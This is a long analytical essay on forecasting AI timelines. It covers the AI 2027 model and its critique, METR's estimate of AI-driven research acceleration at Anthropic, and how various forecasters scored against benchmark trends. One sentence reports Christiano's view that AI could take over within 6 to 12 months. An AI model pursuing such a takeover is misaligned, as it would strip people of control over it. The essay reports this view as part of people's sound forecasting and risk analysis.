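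## AI 2027 and forecasts that bend the line upward

Many people who expect AGI soon argue that progress will speed up rather than follow a straight line. The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, an AI company builds a "superhuman coder" in March 2027 and much more capable systems soon afterwards.

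A superhuman coder isn't AGI. In *Timelines Forecast*, which explains the scenario's dates, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) define it as an AI that can do any coding task in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. It must also need so little computing power that the company can run 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its total. The definition doesn't require the AI to decide which experiments are worth running.

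The simpler of AI 2027's two models starts from METR's chart. It uses the 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. This is a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019 and the roughly 3.5 months it found for the most recent year.

Two assumptions then bend the line upward. The first is *superexponential growth*, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. Lifland gave this a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. In the runs that assume it, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Their main reason is that someone who can manage a one-month project needs few new skills for a two-month project, whereas going from a one-day project to a two-day project may require more.

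The second assumption is that AI speeds up AI research. In Lifland's version, AI tools make algorithmic progress about 1.1 times as fast at the start, and the multiplier rises to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder exists. Every run of the model includes this speedup, so even the runs labelled "exponential" bend upward.

Both claims are about mechanism, and METR's chart directly supports neither. The first could be false if AI learns long tasks less easily than people do. The second could be false if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish, because faster coding would then help little. Wyeth was referring to this kind of feedback when he said the argument was no longer about straight lines.

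### What a 10% reduction does

Here is the difference between constant and shrinking doublings, leaving out the research speed-up:

| Doublings | 80% time horizon | Months needed, constant doublings | Months needed, each doubling 10% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 15 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 hour | 9 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours (about six working weeks) | 45 | 29.3 |
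| 15 | 8,192 hours (about four working years) | 67.5 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 262,144 hours (about 130 working years) | 90 | 39.5 |

The curves differ by only four months after five doublings but by more than four years after twenty, so early data is little help in telling them apart.

If the first doubling takes $T$ months and each later one takes a fraction $d$ of the time before it, then $n$ doublings take

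$$T\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}.$$

When $d$ is below 1, this never exceeds $T/(1-d)$. With $T$ at 4.5 and $d$ at 0.9, the limit is 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

The date is very sensitive to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder needs a ten-year time horizon on tasks like METR's. Starting from March 2025, the trend reaches that horizon in April 2031 if every doubling takes the same time. If each doubling is 5% shorter than the last, the date moves to June 2029. It moves to April 2028 at 10% and July 2027 at 15%.

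### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long attack on the timeline model. Lifland and some of his colleagues answered that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They conceded several mistakes but stood by the superexponential curve.

titotal objected first to the curve's form. The limit of 45 months doesn't depend on how capable AI is today. Someone could set the current horizon to 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and the model would still produce an infinite horizon on the same date. Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because a doubling gets easier as AI becomes more capable, and not because a certain amount of time has passed. That is a reasonable defence of the curve. It also confirms that the date of infinity comes from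 two numbers, the first doubling time and the rate at which doublings shrink, and that the second was a judgment call.

The past data don't determine that rate. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data points, and they matched about equally well. The time horizon reached infinity before 2030 on one curve, but only a few months by then on the other. Lifland and colleagues agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

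titotal also ran the model backwards to see whether it matched history, and it matched badly. The multiplier for AI's help with research fell below 1 in earlier years, as if AI tools had once slowed researchers down. The cause was a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code took the geometric mean of the two multipliers,

$$\sqrt{1.1 \times 8.5} \approx 3.06,$$

when Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1:

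$$1 + \sqrt{0.1 \times 7.5} \approx 1.87.$$

So the model had greatly overestimated how much AI would help along the way. Fixing this made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better, though Lifland and colleagues attributed this largely to luck, since they hadn't checked the fit before publishing.

The best-known picture of the forecast, the steep curve on the *AI 2027* website, also had problems. It didn't come from the model. Lifland had drawn it separately as an illustration, and a separate bug made it rise too quickly in 2025. He and his colleagues apologised, and pointed out that the error had made new results look like weaker support for their forecast than they would have looked against the model's own curve.

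All the corrections together, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid both critics $500.

Lifland and colleagues said they should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. Their main argument, which METR also makes, is that an AGI's time horizon would have no upper limit, so growth must at some point become faster than exponential. This seems right if developers can build AGI with a finite amount of effective compute, but it doesn't establish when that change begins. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before AGI, which Lifland accepts is conceivable.

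Lifland's guess about the timing comes from his own experience as a programmer. He thinks the bend becomes substantial once tasks take weeks or months, because planning and correcting mistakes then matter more than specialised knowledge. He estimated that each doubling gets about 7% easier between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and 30% easier between weeks and years. He calls this weak evidence, though better than most of what is available. He also says that the apparent bend in METR's data adds little to the conceptual arguments, so the upward curve rests mainly on an inside view.

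titotal's broader complaint was that people shouldn't make life decisions on the basis of a model with neither strong theory nor a good record. Lifland and colleagues replied that nobody can avoid the question. A person deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AGI, and ignoring it amounts to assuming that it is far away. They are right about that, but it doesn't follow that the model beats a careful guess. Lifland's 80% range for the horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. With inputs that wide, the model is mostly a way of working out what its builders' intuitions imply.

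### First too fast, then too slow

The first results were a little slower than the forecast. METR put GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the forecast gives about 33 minutes by then, whether or not each doubling is shorter than the last. METR's original straight line, which doubles every seven months, gives 25 minutes. Given METR's error bars, the gap is too small to refute the forecast, but the straight line fit better at that stage. The steeper curve on the website was further off.

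In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its model. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

Eleven months later, the help from AI turned out to be far greater than the new model had allowed for.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

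The figure comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is the 1.9-fold speed-up that Aschenbrenner's investor letter cites. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

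*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

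METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably influenced the one in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that guess. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of what it saw "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that both it and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence.

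One of the redactions is directly relevant to the 80%. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher in METR's report whose favoured explanation for the acceleration was a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic had redacted. Of the eleven researchers METR quotes, two mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor.

dprkay also redrew METR's chart, since the scores themselves are public. A single jump when Anthropic's large Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the points quite well. dprkay's own guess is that the pace has recently doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026. The error bars are wide enough that a single straight line may not be ruled out either.

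A second estimate from inside the company is similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The similarity is some reassurance that the figure isn't a fluke of one index, but the second estimate also comes from Anthropic's data.

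### From 1.7 to a date

In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project converted METR's findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. The arithmetic is roughly

$$1 + 0.8 \times (1.9 - 1) = 1.72.$$

If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is the right one, the same calculation gives 1.3.

For AI to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it has to make researchers more than 1.7 times as productive. The April 2025 forecast assumed that algorithms account for half of AI progress and computing power for the other half. If AI speeds up only the algorithmic half, algorithmic progress has to be 2.4 times as fast for the average to reach 1.7. Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more if experiments slow them down.

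The group estimated that this put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Their own model had also missed badly. In Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive they had made with the model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. He had made that forecast less than three months earlier.

They now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is closer to AGI, will arrive before 2028.

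These forecasts draw on several models, most of them simple extrapolations:

| What they extended | What has to be true | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try | The recent faster pace continues, without speeding up further | July or September 2027 |
| People's own reports of how much AI adds to their work | The reports are accurate and the gains keep growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
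| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | The remaining tasks are as easy to automate as the earlier ones | late 2027 |
| Extra research speed gained per point on Epoch's index | The gain per point keeps increasing in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Better software can keep accelerating progress without more chips | some time in 2027 |
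| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | The model's structure is right and only its inputs were off | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods aren't independent. Several use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures, so an error in either would move more than one date.

Relying on people's reports is also doubtful. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated how much AI helped them, and thought it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that self-reports may be too optimistic, but they also consider an exponential too conservative for this measure, so the two errors could partly cancel.

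The earliest date deserves the most suspicion. To get February 2027, the group discarded every run of its model that didn't match the 1.7. In Kokotajlo's version, that leaves fewer than one run in 25. A model that gave such a low probability to what happened may have the wrong structure, and filtering its runs can't correct that. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May pushes the date later, because it rules out many of the fastest-growing runs. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but couldn't reach a strong conclusion.

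METR's own staff were drawing similar extrapolations. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The piece is a personal reaction, and Cotra hadn't worked on the assessment. The condition matters because a one-off doubling of the pace would bring forward a milestone two years away by only one year, while compounding acceleration could bring it forward by much more.

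The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction and that people should have moved theirs months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He points out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically, as they did in the AI 2027 model.

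### Acceleration outside Anthropic

Epoch AI's April analysis provides evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's private data. On the three measures where progress had sped up, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

That is acceleration, but not quite the kind AI 2027 forecasts, in which each doubling is faster than the last. A new technology could instead raise the growth rate just once. Epoch also tested smoothly bending curves, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and several fit nearly as well as the two lines. The data up to April weren't enough to determine which kind of growth it was.

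The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers hadn't trained their models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. The acceleration could be much smaller in other kinds of work.

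Together with METR's November time horizons, these results make it very likely that progress on checkable tasks has recently accelerated. The evidence that AI is the main cause is weaker, and the evidence that the acceleration will keep compounding is weaker still.

### Whether a broken line supports trusting lines

By METR's central estimate, Anthropic's models reached a level in October 2026 that someone extending the line on Anthropic's index a year earlier would have predicted for September 2027. A forecast of a plateau would have been further off. But the trendline argument is supposed to supply a date, and after only one year this date would have been off by almost a year.

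Advocates can reply that the old line was a lower bound, and they are right that doubters can take no comfort from a line that underestimated progress. But calling it a lower bound is a new claim that requires a reason to rule out a slowdown, because a rate that can double within a year isn't fixed.

The break also makes it harder to decide which line to trust. The new slope on Anthropic's index rests on about a year of data. By Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology forecasts, the typical error of a two-year forecast is about 50% larger with one year of data than with seven. Using the longer record would reduce that error only if the old rate still applied, and METR's evidence suggests it doesn't.

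The people who best predicted the direction of change argued from a mechanism. In April 2025, AI 2027 predicted that AI would speed up AI research well before it could replace the researchers, and something like that seems to have happened. Its estimates of the size of the speed-up were much less reliable. A bug first made them too high, and a later revision made them too low. This is a reason to explain why a line should bend, and not to treat a request for that explanation as a mistake.

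The mechanism could also run into limits. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. By Walton's test, this counts for more than the usual failure to name an obstacle, since METR spent weeks looking and had access to internal data. But the finding covers only one year at one company. dprkay suggests that the cost of the AI researchers use could be a limit. At OpenAI, the heaviest users' spending roughly doubled between 10 July and 15 August, and researchers at the 90th percentile reached $7,500 a day. Four more doublings would take that to $120,000 a day per researcher. Even if the true cost is only a tenth of the listed price, OpenAI couldn't keep doubling the spending every five weeks for long.

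## Forecasters who departed from the line, and how they scored

Doubters who expected METR's time horizons to level off did badly. Wyeth conceded the point, and a new model passed the Wharton sigmoid's ceiling within weeks. But several people who take fast progress seriously also published forecasts that differed from the seven-month doubling trend, and some were too high and others too low.

### Greenblatt: too fast, then too slow

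Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought early in 2025 that progress that year might be very fast. He reasoned that companies were still spending little computing power on reinforcement learning and could multiply it quickly, that OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to train models for long programming tasks, and that some large pretraining runs might have disappointed for reasons that developers could fix. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that such fast progress could have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes that month, while METR's line, starting from one hour in March, gave about 1 hour 40 minutes.

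A few weeks before GPT-5 came out, his median forecast for it was 2 hours 45 minutes, which was 20% too high. He got that median by extending the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, a doubling every four months, from OpenAI's previous model and then lowering the result a little. He called anything above six hours plausible but unlikely. He had seen "reasonably compelling arguments" for very fast progress, but eight hours was never his central forecast, and he did not say how likely that figure was.

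But he had taken the fast scenario seriously enough that its failure changed his timelines. He cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

His next forecast looks too low. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. They had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, but he suspected OpenAI's o3 had caused a one-time jump and that the pace since then was closer to the historical 210 days. Starting from GPT-5, a 210-day doubling time gives a horizon of about 11 hours by 20 November 2026, 170 days gives 15.5 hours, and 135 days gives 25.5 hours. Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours on that date.

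The newest and shortest trend would have worked best, but forecasters couldn't have relied on that as a rule. Three months after GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes. Starting from that model and using 2025's doubling time of 3.5 months, a forecaster would have predicted about 50 hours for November 2026. Two people could both claim to trust the recent trendline and still differ by a factor of two because they started from different models.

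### Cotra's 24 hours

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Extending the 2019–2025 trend from Opus 4.5 gave a little under 20 hours. She went slightly higher because the doubling time in the recent trend might have been shorter than the long-run one.

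By early March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66), Cotra thought the forecast "much too conservative". The results on individual tasks impressed her more than the estimate did. METR estimated that 19 software tasks in its suite would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that agents would have horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure them.

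Part of Cotra's reasoning was that longer tasks are easier to divide. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split, and a year-long project nearly always can. If long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do two weeks of work might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing others. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because people on a project also benefit from understanding the whole of it, and because dividing up a six-month project cleanly could itself take two months. But the argument still gave her a reason, independent of the trendline, to expect measured time horizons to rise sharply.

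With a few weeks left in the year, November's time horizon of 27 hours makes Cotra's January median look good and her March guess look too high. That conclusion is uncertain because METR changed the tasks. Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the old ones, so they could no longer show how much better the next model was. But a time horizon depends on the tasks as well as the model. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old ones of the same length by a factor of two, an error METR considers common, 27 hours would be equivalent to 54 on the old suite, well above Cotra's 80th percentile. If they are easier by that factor, it would be equivalent to 13.5 hours, hardly more than Opus 4.6 had in February.

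The same problem affects the LessWrong post's prediction that tenfold yearly growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to the seven-month doubling time in 2027. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown. But the rise from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 hours in a year is only 2.5 doublings, or one every 4.8 months, which does look like a slowdown. Harder tasks could explain the difference. The prediction for 2027 is still open.

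Cotra had also made ten forecasts about what AI would achieve in 2026, five that she thought about 80% likely and five about 20% likely. Her *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August, with help from two AI models. AI had achieved two of the likelier five, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably achieved a third by making a passable visual novel. It was on track to make a coherent four-minute video, and it was unclear whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Among the less likely five, publishing a paper in a top mathematics journal had happened "in spirit", because AI was proving new theorems, though it still explained them badly, and no AI was close to organising a wedding.

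She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. That seems fair for mathematics, though the overall count was close to what her probabilities implied. She also noted that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

In March, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. She no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate" to rule it out. People usually cite trendlines as grounds for expecting AGI soon, but for years the horizon trend had also been a reason *not* to expect it in any given year, because horizons were obviously too short. Losing that reassurance is a good reason to stop feeling sure that automation won't happen soon, but not much of a reason to expect it by a particular date. Cotra didn't treat it as one, and still thought automation much more likely within three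 to five years than within one.

### Contests and tournaments

Groups of forecasters have a longer record. The MATH forecasts that Aschenbrenner cites come from a 2021 contest that offered prize money for accurate forecasts on four tests. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group had created MATH, set it up. According to his *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), the forecasters expected a best score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and the actual best was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, they expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. They had considered scores that high very unlikely on both tests. Progress was also faster than they expected on a video test, but slower on recognising images that someone had altered to fool the AI.

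The MATH miss was partly bad luck, because Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had thought the forecasters too optimistic. He had also paid a respected forecasting group for a separate prediction about 2026, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that prediction.

Plain extrapolation wouldn't have helped much with MATH because there was hardly any data to extrapolate from. One commenter noted that the only results in 2021 came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the best was 6.9%. The commenter suggested looking at how fast scores on other benchmarks had risen after publication. On one language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This is a proper outside view, and it would have justified a much wider range, but one example picked after the fact isn't enough to determine how wide.

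The best MATH score rose by 43 points in the year to June 2022. Another 43 points would have brought it to about 94% by June 2023, but it reached only 69.6%. Steinhardt's forecast, published in advance, was much closer. He looked at overall trends but also listed the specific improvements he expected, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. The result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. He was partly lucky, because he had forgotten that new models would train on more data, but most of the improvements he listed did happen.

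In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranked himself about level with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. He placed the AI experts from a large 2022 tournament next, then its superforecasters (generalists with strong track records), and last the forecasters he had originally hired. The tournament hadn't asked about 2023, so he judged its participants by comparing their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus.

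That tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on threats to humanity. Three years later the answers to 38 of its 172 questions were known, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported the probability that each group had given to what happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
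| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did poorly, but the four outcomes all depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad is about the probability Christiano gave in his bet with Yudkowsky.

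Advocates of trendlines can also point out that the individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that simply extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the algorithm.

However, that finding covers all 38 questions, including those on nuclear weapons and climate technology. The individuals also failed to beat an algorithm that predicted no change, which would have done terribly on AI benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that both algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The forecasters had also been too *optimistic* about green technology. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but it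 cost $7.50. So the tournament is decent evidence for extrapolating in general, but provides little evidence about whether extrapolation would have beaten these people on AI. The Olympiad result, which was the biggest surprise, had almost no earlier trend to extrapolate from.

More recent forecasters have done better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people. Most were fairly junior, and half expected AI to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix problems in real software, and too low on Cybench, a set of security challenges. Some of those who explained their Cybench forecasts hadn't extended the existing trend, and doing so would probably have made their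 forecasts more accurate.

The median forecast for the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the true figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given people an outdated starting point, but forecasts based on the correct one would still have been too low. Even threefold yearly growth, the high end of what people were assuming, would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

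Here are the numerical forecasts together, with a dash where there is no trendline to compare:

| Forecast | Simple line | Forecast value | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steinhardt's contest: MATH, June 2022 | – | 12.7% | 50.3% | too low |
| Steinhardt's contest: MMLU, June 2022 | – | 57.1% | about 68% | too low |
| 2025 survey: SWE-bench Verified | – | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
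| 2025 survey: Cybench | – | 62% | 82% | too low |
| 2025 survey: AI revenue | up to $19.2 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario: horizon in August 2025 | 1 h 40 min | 8 h | 2 h 17 min | too high |
| Greenblatt's median: GPT-5's horizon | 1 h 40 min | 2 h 45 min | 2 h 17 min | slightly too high |
| Greenblatt in August 2025: horizon in November 2026 | 11 h | 15.5 h | up to 27 h, new tasks | too low |
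| Cotra in January: horizon at the end of 2026 | just under 20 h | 24 h | up to 27 h so far, new tasks | slightly too low |
| Cotra in March: horizon at the end of 2026 | just under 20 h | over 100 h | up to 27 h so far, new tasks | too high so far |
| LessWrong post: doubling time in 2026 | 3.5 months | rising towards 7 months | 3.6 months | too slow so far |

On time horizons, the three forecasts slightly above the long-run trendline were more accurate than the line, while the two far above it were less accurate. This gives some support to starting with a trend and adjusting it modestly. But these are only five forecasts by two people, all about one measure during one acceleration. Had progress slowed instead, adjusting upward would have made their forecasts less accurate than the line.

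### Schrittwieser's reading of the record

Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, made the bolder claim in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025) that extending straight lines on graphs would probably predict the future better than most experts do. He argued that people who dismissed AI progress saw that AI still made mistakes and concluded that it would never do the work well. He compared them to people who dismissed Covid in early 2020, when case numbers were small but doubling.

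He deserves credit for giving dates. His first prediction was that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February, four months early, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The evidence for that model is shaky, but extrapolating back from November's 27 hours at METR's latest doubling time still gives about 11 hours at the end of June. So the prediction was right at a 50% success rate. Most employers would expect a higher rate from someone they left alone for a day, and at 80% the horizons are several times shorter.

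He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. He based this on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. By that measure, the prediction came true a year early, in December 2025, when OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 had won or tied about 71% of the comparisons.

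In GDPval, however, the model is given a well-defined assignment, and a large part of many jobs is working out what the assignment should be. That takes judgment, and Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. Schrittwieser's dates have held up better than most experts' in this period. They support steps 1 to 3 of the trendline argument but barely change the case for step 4, because an AI can win most GDPval comparisons and still be unable to do the job.

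His record also isn't clearly better than that of the experts who looked closely. Cotra's January forecast and Greenblatt's median for GPT-5 were about as accurate as his first prediction. Extrapolation clearly beats only the people who expected a plateau or who, like the superforecasters of 2022, weren't following AI closely.

### Patel and Erdil

Some of these people lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. Kokotajlo, for instance, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind in November was the most widely noticed.

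In *Timelines June 2025* (2025), Patel had called the models of the day "magical" but found it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of them. He blamed their lack of continual learning. An employee becomes useful over months by picking up context and learning from mistakes, while a model starts each session about where it started the last. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. Because his claim was about a missing ability, no benchmark trend was direct evidence for or against it. He later said that models were becoming impressive as fast as people with short timelines predicted, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predicted. Epoch AI thought the survey largely supported this, except that revenue had grown faster than even the optimists expected.

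On 13 November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's sudden progress in mathematics.

That is not a trendline argument either. Patel expects AI research to go the way mathematics did, which is an analogy between two fields, and he was struck by how abruptly progress in mathematics came. The analogy works well for the parts of AI research that a computer can check, but less well for the rest, such as choosing what to study. Proving theorems also doesn't require a model to learn on the job, so the advance in mathematics doesn't show that models have overcome Patel's old obstacle. It may show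 that AI can do a great deal of research without overcoming it.

Paul Christiano, who argued for gradual progress in 2021, has also become more alarmed. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Ege Erdil still expects full automation later, with a median of 2040. But in the discussion that Patel hosted, he also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. That is a high probability over about two years for someone who represents the slow side of the debate.

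He and people like Lifland disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what those scores imply. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect the same scores as everyone else and still have long timelines if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close AI is to replacing human workers. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI after 2030 did slightly better on the questions than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. Short-term accuracy therefore doesn't show whose AGI date to trust. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking which kinds of forecasters predict AI progress best and weighting their longer-term forecasts accordingly. But in the 2022 tournament, people's short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

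Erdil rejects step 4, so further progress along METR's line gives him little reason to change his date. Revenue is a better test of his position, because customers pay for work that is useful to them. In a 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Erdil described a future in which individual AI companies might be earning about $30 billion a year after ten years. By December 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were already earning at that rate.

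## Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google compared with the extrapolations

Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but not how much of a job it can do unaided. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published more direct evidence of how well AI does the research tasks their staff give it. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares this evidence with the time horizons that forecasters had been extrapolating, and finds the forecasts far too high.

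Naam is an unusual skeptic because he made his name by trusting a trend. The introduction to his earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), credits him with predicting the boom in solar power and batteries long before most people did. He accepts that AI's test scores are rising fast and calls many of the forecasters' past predictions "stunningly accurate", but he denies that the scores show what AI can do at work. A benchmark is easy to score only if a computer can mark its tasks as passed or failed, and Naam argues that this favours clear-cut problems over the messy ones that fill a working day.

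### How OpenAI scored its agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to examine the tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

In November OpenAI published new figures using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

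| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

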